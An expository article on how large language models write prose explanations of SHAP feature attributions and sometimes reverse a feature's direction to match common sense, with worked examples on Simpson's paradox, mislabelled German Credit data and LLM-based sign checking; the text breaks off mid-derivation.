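# When Language Models Replace Feature Attributions with Common Sense in Explaining Predictions

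## From a prediction to a written explanation

Banks, schools and hospitals use predictive models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, a student will pass or a patient will have a stroke. The more accurate models tend to be too complex for anyone to see why a person received a particular score. A common remedy is a *feature attribution*, a list of numbers showing how much each input feature, such as age, savings or past grades, raised or lowered a single prediction. Lay readers struggle with such lists, so researchers have begun using large language models to turn them into a few sentences of prose. The prose is fluent and mostly accurate, but occasionally it gives the wrong direction for a feature's effect, contradicting the sign of the number in the prompt. Some of these reversals occur where the number goes against common sense.

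In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (XAI is short for explainable AI), He and Martens (2026) trained a random forest, a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees, to predict whether students would pass an exam. For one student, index 11 in their Student dataset, the attribution table gave the absence of family support a positive value, meaning it had raised the predicted chance of passing. But DeepSeek-V3-0324, the language model used to explain the table in words, described the lack of family support as counting against the student.

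Most people would have guessed the same. A *prior* is a belief like this about how a feature relates to an outcome, held before seeing the evidence. Family support is a *counterintuitive feature* here, meaning that its attributed direction contradicts common belief. The *narrator* is the person or system that turns the table into prose, and the *narrative* is that prose. An *override* occurs when the narrator states the direction its prior suggests instead of the one in the table.

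He and Martens reached their diagnosis by reading the faulty narratives and sorting them by apparent cause, and they attributed many of the other errors to chance. The label for any single student is therefore a judgement, because a random error in the same direction would look the same in the narrative.

### The steps in between

The sentence about family support came at the end of a chain of steps that most studies of such narratives share.

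1. A predictive model, usually a random forest, takes one person's features and returns a probability.
2. A program computes an attribution for each feature. It sorts the features by the absolute size of their attributions and usually keeps only the top few. He and Martens kept four; Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, kept three.
3. A script writes these rows into a prompt, together with background on the data and instructions for the text.
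4. The narrator reads the prompt and writes the narrative.

The language model receives only the prompt. It has no access to the random forest, so it cannot rerun the prediction with family support switched on. The table is its only source of information about the prediction.

### What the numbers mean

The usual numbers are SHAP values (from SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They are based on a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the change in earnings when that member joins, averaged over all the groups of colleagues the member could have joined. SHAP treats the features as the team and the prediction as the earnings.

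Write $F$ for the set of all features, and $v(S)$ for the prediction one would expect from the model when knowing only the features in the subset $S$. The attribution of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ joins the features already known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change that feature $i$ produces across all possible orderings. The averaging is necessary because in most models a feature's effect depends on the order, and the same feature may change the prediction a lot when it comes first but hardly at all when it comes last.

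Two features are enough to see this at work. Take an invented student who has no family support and two past failures, and an invented model with these expected chances of passing:

| Known features | Expected chance of passing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| No family support | 0.66 |
| Past failures | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.48 |

If family support comes first, it raises the chance from 0.60 to 0.66 (+0.06). If it comes second, it raises the chance from 0.40 to 0.48 (+0.08). Its attribution is the average, +0.07. Past failures lower the chance by 0.20 when they come first and by 0.18 (from 0.66 to 0.48) when they come second, so their attribution is −0.19. The two attributions sum to −0.12, exactly the change from the baseline of 0.60 to the final prediction of 0.48. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and it holds for any number of features.

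*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) compares a narrative with its table on sign, rank and value. The *sign* is the direction of the attribution, minus for past failures and plus for the missing family support. The *rank* is the order of importance by the attribution's absolute size, which puts past failures first even though their attribution is negative. The *value* is the feature's own entry for this student (two failures, "no" for family support), which is easy to confuse with the attribution.

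Suppose a narrator writes that the student's two past failures weighed most heavily, and that the lack of support at home reduced the chances further. The ranks and values are right, but one of the two signs is wrong, and a reader can't tell that from the sentence. If the narrator had also given the sizes, a careful reader could have caught the error by adding them up, because −0.19 and −0.07 would lower the chance to 0.34, not 0.48.

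Narrators also get signs wrong through ordinary mistakes. In a short narrative about another student from He and Martens, the language model gave the student's score for going out as 5 instead of the 4 in the table, swapped the ranks of going out and past failures, and turned the negative contribution of weekend drinking into a positive one. So a wrong sign may suggest that the model overrode an attribution with common sense, but it doesn't prove it.

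### What the narrator receives

The prompt that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used is typical, and He and Martens reused most of it. It opens with the goal of the explanation, a short account of how SHAP works and a description of the dataset. A table follows, with each row giving a feature's name, its SHAP value, its value for this case, its average over the training data and a short description. Their football example predicts whether a team will supply the Man of the Match. Goals have a SHAP value of 0.134, and the team scored 2, compared with an average of 1.3. Attempts on goal have a SHAP value of −0.051, and the team made 8, compared with an average of 12.3. The prompt also gives the predicted probability and some format rules: no lists, about ten sentences, and only the four most important features.

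The sign of a SHAP value in a binary prediction depends on which outcome counts as positive, because a feature that raises the chance of passing lowers the chance of failing by the same amount. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore supply SHAP values for only one outcome and instruct the narrator to describe every contribution relative to that outcome.

Van den Bulck and colleagues write for people who have just received an adverse decision, and they changed the prompt accordingly. The narrator gets the applicant's whole profile rather than just the top features, and the averages come from applicants the model accepted. They include the feature values because they think a narrator cannot write a coherent account of someone's situation from SHAP scores alone. That seems right, but a row labelled "no family support", with a description attached, also lets the narrator draw on its prior about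 what matters, which it could not do with a row labelled "feature 7: +0.07".

More importantly, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also ask the narrator to emphasise the sign and rank of each feature and briefly suggest why the feature could have contributed that way. The table contains no such reasons. A SHAP value measures how far a feature moved the model's output, not the mechanism, so the narrator has to supply the reason from its general knowledge. This is easy for goals, whose positive contribution the example narrative calls logical, since scoring is central to how a team performs.

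The same instruction is difficult to follow in the case of the student without family support. The narrator can report the positive direction and say that the table contains no reason for it. It can keep the direction and make up a reason, perhaps that students without help at home become more independent. This is a *rationalisation*, because the sign is right but nothing in the data supports the reason. Or it can write what its general knowledge suggests, which is the override. A real reason for the surprising direction may well exist, in the data or in the way the model learned from them, but the prompt does not contain it.

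### Why anyone wanted stories

The practice goes back to *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023). Its practical objection to SHAP was that the method assigns a number to every feature, often dozens, and leaves the data scientist to make up a story when a rejected applicant asks why. People in finance and fraud detection were already writing such stories by hand. There are also legal reasons for written explanations. European data protection rules require clear and plain language, and Van den Bulck and colleagues point to Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation.

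Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 the SHAP table and asked for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the model could have made its prediction, in at most eight sentences. In a survey, lay respondents found the narratives convincing in 93.2% of cases, and data scientists in 77.8%. In a separate test with 68 people and a credit-scoring model, 83.8% picked the right one-sentence summary of a decision after reading a narrative, compared with 33.8% after looking at a SHAP plot. When asked how a change in two features would affect the decision, 64.7% answered correctly with the narrative and 48.5% with the plot.

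The comprehension results are a good argument for narratives. The convincingness figures are weaker evidence than they look. The lay respondents saw the applicant's features and the narrative but not the SHAP values, so they could not have noticed a reversed sign. The data scientists saw the values and were less often convinced, though they differ from the lay group in other ways too. Five of them objected that the narratives rested on assumptions that might not be correct, and one described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts".

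One of the narratives that Martens and colleagues print shows how mixed the output can be. It concerns a loan applicant who had duly repaid existing credits, and it reports, against what one would expect, that credit history counted as a risk. GPT-4 kept a counterintuitive direction there. The same narrative has the applicant living in their own house, while the profile lists them as renting. (The profile also has "real estate" under property, which may be where the house came from.)

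A cautious designer might respond by having the language model only restate the table. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, call that a description and argue that it is not enough. They write up one SHAP list as both a description and a narrative, for a credit applicant whom the prediction model rated a good risk. The description lists the credit amount of 3,632 euros as the most important feature, with a contribution of +0.13, followed by age (22), with −0.12, and so on. In the narrative, the credit amount pushes the decision toward bad risk, the applicant's age is the strongest factor against that, and renting further reduces the concern.

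The description can hardly reverse a direction, since it only copies numbers. But the reader has to work out that a plus sign here means *worse* credit, in a text that opens with a good rating. The narrative spares the reader this work by stating every feature's direction in words, but the narrator's priors can influence each choice of verb. A loan officer might well expect youth and renting to count against an applicant. In this example they count in favour, and the narrative states both directions correctly.

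Cedro and Martens go further, with a rule that a narrative should identify the cause-effect mechanisms behind a prediction. One of their measures of narrative quality counts causal phrases such as "due to" and "as a result", but it cannot detect whether the stated causes are real. A SHAP list supplies no causes beyond the size and direction of each feature's contribution.

### Two standards and two links

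The lay respondents in 2023 judged *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation and takes it to be the model's reasoning.

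They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. They want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which studies a different kind of generated explanation, still uses their definitions and their graded view of faithfulness.

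An override is almost by definition plausible and unfaithful, because the narrator departs from the table in the direction that readers already expect. Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term "plausible falsehoods" for statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. This term is slightly broader than override because it also covers cases where a language model distorts the facts to justify a rejection that the top features do not support.

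However, a narrative can be unfaithful to the attribution table or to the model. These are different failures, because the table can itself misrepresent the model. *Faithfulness to the attribution* means that the narrative agrees with the table. *Faithfulness to the model* means that it agrees with what the predictive model does, which requires both that the narrative match the table and that the table represent the model accurately.

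The link between narrative and table is unusually easy to inspect because anyone with the table can compare the two line by line. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness therefore does not apply to it. The link between table and model is harder to inspect. Computing $v(S)$ requires the model's prediction without some of its inputs, but most models cannot run with inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee substitute an average over the missing features, and in practice often simplify further by assuming that the features are independent of one another. They also prove that only one attribution satisfies local accuracy and two other reasonable conditions. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the proof takes $v$ as given and does not specify how to choose it.

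That choice can determine whether an attribution is positive or negative. Suppose another way of averaging over the missing features gave the invented student an expected chance of 0.50 instead of 0.66 when family support is the only known feature. Family support would then change the chance by −0.10 when it comes first and by +0.08 when it comes second, so its attribution would be −0.01. Past failures would get −0.11. The total is still −0.12 and the prediction is still 0.48, but the missing family support now counts slightly against the student. Both tables are calculated correctly, but they use different definitions of what it means not to know a feature.

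He and Martens set this problem aside by assuming that the table is faithful to the model, as do Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues. The assumption is harmless for measuring what narrators do with a table. But where the table is wrong about the model, a narrator that overrides it could still give the right direction, though only by luck. The narrator's prior is about students in general, while the explanation should describe what one particular random forest did with one student's data. The forest may have learned something false about family support, and in that case a positive attribution would be faithful to the model even though the model is wrong.

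## Why a correct attribution can contradict common sense

A positive attribution for missing family support describes the model. Readers can easily take it to mean that unsupported students in the data passed more often, or that family support actually does harm. An attribution's direction can be surprising for several different reasons, which call for different responses, from editing the model to correcting a word in the prompt.

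### Asthma and pneumonia

In the best-known case, a large research project in the mid-1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule reflected a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, and the care was so effective that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds another likely reason: people with asthma pay more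 attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

An attribution showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have described both the model and the data correctly. But using it to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous. Asthmatics were low-risk because of the care they received, and a hospital that relied on the prediction would have sent them home without that care.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They also knew ways to remove the pattern from the neural networks, such as retraining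 without the asthma feature, but they worried about patterns they hadn't found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Their new model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a graph shows how much asthma contributes. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and because this effect can be read directly from the model, the surprising result was not an attribution method's error. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more intensive care, but they would investigate before editing the model.

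Whether the model needs editing depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited model good for health insurers but wants it repaired before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how asthmatics fare with the care they normally get, whereas a doctor deciding on admission needs to know how they would fare without that care.

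Selection can have the same effect even when no treatment is involved. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. For car products, the word "fit" predicted a negative review. Customers expect a part to fit, so they seldom praise it for fitting but complain when it doesn't. The association accurately reflects how people write reviews, but it doesn't mean that buyers dislike parts that fit.

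### A cause the model cannot see

Family support could look harmful for a similar reason. In an invented group of 200 students, half are struggling at school. Families mostly help the ones who need it, so 80 of the 100 struggling students get support, compared with 20 of the others.

| | With family support | Without family support |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling students | 40 of 80 pass (50%) | 8 of 20 pass (40%) |
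| Other students | 19 of 20 pass (95%) | 72 of 80 pass (90%) |
| All students | 59 of 100 pass (59%) | 80 of 100 pass (80%) |

Supported students have a higher pass rate in both groups, by ten percentage points among the struggling students and by five among the others. But in the bottom row the supported students do much worse, because most of them were struggling to begin with. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Struggling is a common cause here, since it prompts families to help and also makes failure more likely.

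A model that isn't given which students are struggling can learn only from the bottom row. It predicts 0.80 for a student without support and 0.59 for a student with it, and its average prediction is 0.695. With a single feature there is only one order to consider, so the SHAP value of having no support is 0.80 − 0.695 = +0.105. This value correctly describes the model and the data. But if the differences within each group reflect what support does, the value is wrong about the effect of support, and more students would fail if a school discouraged parents from helping.

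Something similar may have happened with the real student whose lack of support DeepSeek reported as a disadvantage, although the prediction model in that case had other features, such as past failures, that partly reveal who is struggling. In the invented example, the narrator's prior is true, since support does help. Overriding the attribution would still be unfaithful, because the prediction went up when the support was missing.

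### Overlapping features

Now suppose the model's inputs include whether a student is struggling, and it predicts the four pass rates in the upper rows exactly. It gives a student who is not struggling and has no support a 0.90 chance of passing, and would give 0.95 with support. Support would raise the student's chance, but the attribution for the missing support is not necessarily negative, because its sign again depends on how SHAP averages over unknown features.

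When only the lack of support is known, SHAP can average in two ways. *Conditional* averaging uses only the students who have no support. Eighty of those hundred are not struggling, so the result is 0.80. *Interventional* averaging ignores the link between the two features and uses all students, half of whom are struggling, which gives 0.65.

| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
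| None | 0.695 | 0.695 |
| No support | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Not struggling | 0.91 | 0.925 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Attribution of no support** | **+0.0475** | **−0.035** |

In the conditional column, learning first that a student has no support raises the expected chance by 0.105, because it suggests that the student is doing fine. Learning it second lowers the chance by only 0.01, so the average of the two changes is positive. In the interventional column, both changes are negative (−0.045 and −0.025).

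Researchers disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional averaging, and they often describe the choice as one between explanations that are "true to the model" and "true to the data". The argument for interventional averaging is that it gives zero attribution to any feature the model ignores, whereas conditional averaging may not. If the model used only whether a student was struggling, and predicted 0.48 or 0.91 accordingly, the lack of support would still receive a conditional attribution of about +0.06 for the same student. The argument for conditional averaging is that it uses only combinations of features that occur in the data. Interventional averaging may require a prediction for a pregnant man, and since no such case appeared in training, that prediction could be almost anything.

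The interventional version seems better for telling a student why a model gave a particular score, as long as the combinations are realistic. A student told that the lack of support helped would reasonably think that support would have lowered the model's score, when it would have raised it. Someone exploring what the data contain might prefer the conditional version. Readers can't tell which version was used from a column headed "SHAP value". Van den Bulck and colleagues, for example, used TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree-based models whose software offers more than one way of averaging.

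When two features overlap, the direction of a feature's effect can also be arbitrary in the model itself. Suppose students' grades from two consecutive terms are almost identical. A model that doubles the first grade and subtracts the second will predict nearly the same as one that uses the first grade alone. For the model that uses both grades, the attribution correctly shows that a higher second grade lowers the prediction. But the data hardly distinguish the two models, so the minus sign is an accident of training and carries no information about the world.

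Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, tested whether the signs of SHAP values match the true directions of the features' effects. They generated data from linear formulas, so they knew each feature's true effect. The signs often failed to match, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. Correlation between features also worsened it, but the match was poor even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

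The main reason they give is that a SHAP value compares a feature with its average. In a linear model where feature $i$ has weight $\beta_i$, value $x_i$ and average $\bar{x}_i$, the interventional attribution is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

The sign therefore depends on both the weight and whether the value is above or below the average. The football team in the earlier example made 8 attempts on goal, compared with an average of 12.3, and its attempts had a SHAP value of −0.051. The SHAP value is negative because the team shot less than usual, not because shooting hurts a team. Dividing −0.051 by the difference of −4.3 gives about +0.012 per attempt, which has the expected sign, though it is an exact slope only if the model is linear. Ragodos and colleagues recommend this division as the most immediate improvement, but they found that it only partly solves the problem.

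Much of their result therefore concerns people who read SHAP values as slopes, and is weaker evidence against SHAP as a description of a single prediction. But the misreading is common. Of 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME (a similar attribution method), 42% used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data rather than the model. A narrator makes the same mistake if it writes that attempts on goal, rather than the low number of attempts, lowered the team's chances.

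### Wrong labels in the German Credit data

Sometimes a correct attribution seems wrong because of how the dataset labels its values. The German Credit dataset, which researchers still use widely to test credit-scoring methods, contains a thousand loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. Van den Bulck and colleagues describe three of its values as favourable although they sound unfavourable: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a "critical" credit history. Narrators often get the direction of these values wrong.

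If a "critical" credit history counts in an applicant's favour in the German credit data, the label is most likely wrong. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping reported that many category labels were wrong in the popular release of the data, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository distributes as *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). The repository now also hosts a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), with a description that mentions "severe errors" in the old coding. According to Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, eleven of the 20 predictors needed correcting. The wrong labels included those for checking accounts, savings and credit history.

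An older German code table supports the correction. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen* reproduces it from a data archive in Munich, along with the share of good and bad loans in each category. The old English labels appear with their code numbers in SAS's *Variable Layout for SAMPSIO.DMAGECR (German Credit Data Set)*, from the statistics software company. Putting the two side by side, and converting the shares into counts, gives this for credit history:

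| Code | Old English label | Original German label (translated) | Loans that went bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No credits taken, or all repaid duly | Hesitant repayment in the past | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| 1 | All credits at this bank repaid duly | Critical account, or credits at other banks | 28 of 49 (57%) |
| 2 | Existing credits repaid duly so far | No credits so far, or all repaid | 169 of 530 (32%) |
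| 3 | Delays in the past | Existing credits at this bank in good order | 28 of 88 (32%) |
| 4 | Critical account, or credits at other banks | Earlier credits at this bank repaid properly | 50 of 293 (17%) |

Under the old labels, customers who had repaid everything were the worst risks, and those with critical accounts were the best. The German labels put the categories in roughly the order that a loan officer would expect. (The percentages are high because whoever assembled the sample included far more bad loans than the bank really had, 30% instead of about 5%. The comparison between categories still holds.)

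The other two values have the same explanation. The old release labels code 4 for the checking account as "no checking account", but the code originally meant a balance of at least 200 marks or a salary account held for at least a year. Only 12% of those loans went bad, compared with 49% for customers who really had no account. The savings code that the old release labels as unknown or no savings originally meant savings of at least 1,000 marks.

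The predictive model was trained on the codes, not on these words. It learned that category 4 was safe, and an attribution that shows this is right about the model and the data, and probably about the world as well. Only the description in the prompt is false. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) makes this point about the label for foreign workers, which is reversed in the old release. The paper says the error has no effect on numerical results but can lead to "potentially counterintuitive explanations". It is therefore a serious problem for a language model that reads the label, though a minor one for a classifier.

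Van den Bulck and colleagues seem to have used the old labels. They list 98 foreign workers among the 100 German Credit applicants they sampled, but under the corrected labels the whole dataset contains only 37. The old release also still circulates elsewhere. *Representation Fidelity* (2026), which compares applicants' data with prose descriptions of them, prints a profile with both "critical account" and "foreign worker: yes".

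A narrator that presents the "critical" history as a disadvantage contradicts the table, so this override is rightly counted as a sign error, even though the prior behind it, that critical accounts are risky, was correct. If the narrator keeps the positive direction instead, applicants who repaid their loans read that their critical history helped them, which is not much better. A rationalisation would add a reason why critical accounts are safe. The useful response would have been to report the surprising result to someone who could check the labels, which went uncorrected in the popular release for 25 years.

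Even with correct labels, an attribution can contradict common sense. Szepannek and Lübke worked with the corrected data and found that owning a car, life insurance or real estate went with a *higher* risk. In the German code table, 44% of the loans to owners of houses or land went bad, compared with 21% of those to people with no known assets. Szepannek and Lübke saw no plausible business reason for this and removed the feature. The pattern may come from selection, because the dataset contains only loans that the bank granted. If the bank lent to people without assets only when the rest of their application was strong, the data would make people without assets look like safer borrowers than they are. This explanation is a guess, but removing a feature because it seems implausible would hide this kind of pattern.

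Codes for missing values can cause similar confusion. In the pneumonia data, a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, usually means that nobody ordered the test or the staff assumed a normal result. Caruana and colleagues found that the model lowered the risk for these patients, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. A narrator given only "blood urea nitrogen: 0" and a healthy range of 10 to 20 would have good reason not to expect a lower risk.

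### Small samples and estimation errors

Some attributions have surprising directions because the model learned a pattern that arose by chance. Nine of the thousand German loans paid for a holiday, and only one of the nine went bad. A model could learn that people who borrow for holidays are unusually likely to repay. But even if holiday loans went bad at the sample's overall rate of 30%, a group of nine would contain at most one bad loan about 20% of the time. An attribution based on this pattern would correctly describe the model and the nine loans, but the pattern could easily fail to hold for new holiday loans.

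Qu and colleagues separate such cases from surprising patterns that are real. They trained each classifier on 200,000 reviews and studied only words that also predicted the rating in reviews the classifier had not seen. A pattern that comes from a handful of cases usually fails this test, but "fit" passed it.

The attribution can also be wrong about the model. Calculating exact SHAP values for 20 features requires the expected prediction for about a million subsets ($2^{20}$). General-purpose programs therefore evaluate a sample of the subsets, so the result varies somewhat from run to run, and an attribution close to zero may change sign. TreeSHAP avoids this by using the structure of the trees, but its results still depend on the kind of averaging chosen. Narratives usually cover only the few largest attributions, so sampling error probably causes surprises less often than the other sources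 do.

### Finding the source

The narrator cannot settle any of this from the prompt. An analyst with access to the model and the data can get quite far:

1. **Check the label.** Compare the feature's codes with the original documentation, and look at how many cases fall into each category. A German bank of the 1970s with 96% foreign workers among its borrowers should have raised suspicion.
2. **Compare the value with the average.** A negative attribution for a below-average value is often just what one would expect.
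3. **Change the feature and rerun the model.** Keep everything else about the person fixed, switch "no family support" to "family support", and see whether the prediction rises or falls. In the invented example, the model that cannot see who is struggling drops from 0.80 to 0.59, so it really does count the missing support in the student's favour. The model that can see it rises from 0.90 to 0.95, which contradicts the conditional attribution of +0.0475. A single rerun tests one combination of features, while SHAP averages over many, so it is worth repeating the change for other students and avoiding combinations that never occur.
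4. **Recompute the attribution.** If the rerun and the table disagree, try the other kind of averaging and, where the program samples, a larger sample. A sign that changes with the averaging points to overlapping features, and one that changes between identical runs points to sampling error.
5. **Look for the pattern in the data.** Count the cases behind it and check whether it holds in data that the model did not see in training. Training the model again on a different sample also helps, since an accidental direction may disappear.
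6. **Ask what else differs between the groups.** If the pattern is real, compare people who are alike in other respects, as with the struggling students, and ask those who handled the cases how they treated them. The pneumonia researchers got their explanation by asking the doctors. No rerun could have supplied it, because changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in the model does not change the care that the patients in the records received.

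## How a reversed direction is detected in a narrative

Checking thousands of narratives against their attribution tables by hand is too slow, and ordinary code can't check whether a sentence about missing family support agrees with an attribution of +0.07. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore use a second language model, the *extractor*, to turn each narrative back into a table, which a simple rule then compares with the original.

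### Extraction and scoring

The extractor receives the narrative, some background on the dataset, and the names and descriptions of all the model's features, but not the attributions. If it were given an attribution of +0.07 with an ambiguous sentence, it might copy the plus sign, and the comparison would show no error.

For each feature in the narrative, the extractor returns the rank, the sign (+1 or −1), the value if the narrative gives one, and the *assumption*, a one-sentence summary of the reason offered. Take this invented narrative:

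> Two past failures lowered this student's chance of passing the most. The lack of family support lowered it further, because help at home helps students keep up with their work. Twelve absences also lowered it, while regular studying raised it slightly.

The first three columns below show the original table, and the others show what the extractor would return.

| Feature | Attribution | Value | Extracted rank | Extracted sign | Extracted value |
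|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | −0.19 | 2 | 1 | − | 2 |
| Family support | +0.07 | no | 2 | **−** | no |
| Absences | −0.05 | 10 | 3 | − | **12** |
| Study time | +0.03 | 3 | 4 | + | none |

The same formula gives the accuracy for ranks, signs and values:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)$$

Here $x_j$ is the extracted entry for feature $j$ and $x_j^*$ is the true one. $\delta$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, $n$ is the number of features in the narrative, and $m$ is the number of features with no extracted entry ($\varnothing$). Sign accuracy is 3/4 because the narrative reverses the sign of family support. Rank accuracy is 100%. Value accuracy is 2/3 because the value for absences is wrong and study time is excluded, since it has no extracted value.

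He and Martens changed the formula so that a missing entry counts as correct, which would raise the value accuracy here to 3/4. Their formula gives a perfect value score to a narrative without numbers. The change hardly affects sign accuracy, because the extractor always has to supply a sign.

Omission is a bigger problem because $n$ in the original formula covers only the features that the narrative mentions, so a narrator could raise its sign accuracy to 100% by leaving out family support. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore record separately whether each of the top three features appears. Their five narrators mentioned between 94.3% and 99.9% of these features. The two small models left out the most, mainly in the German Credit data, which has misleading labels. It is unknown whether the omitted features were the counterintuitive ones.

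### How well the extractor reads

To test whether the extractor misses errors, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues produced 60 faulty narratives by shuffling the attributions among the top four features before GPT-4o wrote the text. They then had GPT-4o extract the result, and comparing it with the true table flagged all 60 narratives.

The research team tested the check for false alarms on 60 narratives that its members had written by hand. The check flagged eight. Seven of these contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to settle, so only the eighth was a false alarm. Assuming that the 52 unflagged narratives were all correct, the check wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct narratives.

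These results are good, but the first test was easy. Shuffling four values moves three of them on average, and a single rank or sign error was enough to flag the narrative. An override usually looks different, with one reversed sign in an otherwise accurate text, and nobody tested that case on its own. Sixty narratives is also a small sample. A check that missed 5% of faulty narratives would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 60. Later work relies heavily on this test. He and Martens cite it as a reason for not looking for missed errors, and Van den Bulck and colleagues cite it when discussing the same risk.

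The audit that Van den Bulck and colleagues published in November 2026 is more informative about individual signs. They used Grok 4.20 as the extractor because language models tend to favour text from their own model family, and none of the narrators came from its developer, xAI. They checked the extractions of 100 randomly chosen narratives by hand, and 94 were fully correct. The other six contained three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of the top three features and one missed probability. With three features per narrative, one of about 300 signs was wrong.

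### Vague wording and disagreeing extractors

Some narratives are unclear about what the extractor is supposed to find. In a football narrative from He and Martens, ball possession "slightly" improved the team's odds and attempts on goal gave a "minor" boost, so it is unclear which feature mattered more. Another narrative listed a student's past failures last, as the table required, but introduced them with "most critically", and the extractor ranked them second.

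Signs are easier to extract, because most sentences make clear whether a feature helped or hurt. But the extraction prompts accept only plus or minus, so if a narrative says that family circumstances "also played a role", the extractor has to guess. Because it has read the feature descriptions, its guess would probably follow common sense. For a counterintuitive feature, the check would then report a reversed sign even though the narrator had stated no direction. An extractor with strong priors would therefore tend to exaggerate the number of overrides. None of the three studies reports extraction errors separately for counterintuitive features, so the size of this effect is unknown. Allowing the extractor to answer "not stated" would remove much of it.

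Measured sign accuracy also depends on which language model extracts the signs. He and Martens had five models read the same 100 narratives, which contain 400 feature statements. Average sign accuracy ranged from 94.7% with Llama 3.3 70B to 96.4% with GPT-5, which corresponds to about 21 and 14 reversed signs. The Llama figure also varied between 94.0% and 95.3% over repeated readings, even with the randomness setting at zero.

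Taking a majority vote of the five models helped in most cases but did not eliminate misreadings. He and Martens examined 18 narratives that the majority still misread. In ten of them, two of the five models had read the text correctly. Only one model had done so in another four, and none had in the remaining four. Many of these errors come from wording that people could also disagree about, so a better extractor would fix only some of them, and a narrator that states each direction plainly would fix more.

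### Why a high average can hide every override

Even with a perfect extractor, average sign accuracy is a poor measure of overrides. Suppose 20 of 400 feature statements concern counterintuitive features. A narrator that ignores the table and always follows common sense scores 95%, although it is wrong about every feature whose direction a reader could not have guessed. For comparison, the 100 narratives that He and Martens started from also contained 400 statements and scored 95.8%.

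Three invented narrators show how little the average reveals:

| Narrator | Correct on 380 agreeing features | Correct on 20 conflicting features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows common sense | 380 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 95% |
| Follows the table, with random slips | 361 (95%) | 19 (95%) | 95% |
| Usually follows the table, sometimes overrides it | 361 (95%) | 12 (60%) | 93% |

The narrator in the bottom row has the lowest average, although it is far more useful than the one that never uses the table. Van den Bulck and colleagues report that, on real data from German Credit, GPT-4o mini had a sign accuracy of 60.5% but never correctly described the three favourable values with misleading labels.

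The remedy is to score agreeing and conflicting features separately. This also helps to tell overrides from random errors. Suppose a narrator overrides the table with probability $o$, and otherwise follows it but slips with probability $e$. On a conflicting feature, both an override and a slip produce the wrong sign. On an agreeing feature, following common sense gives the right sign, so only slips cause errors. Subtracting the two error rates leaves the override rate:

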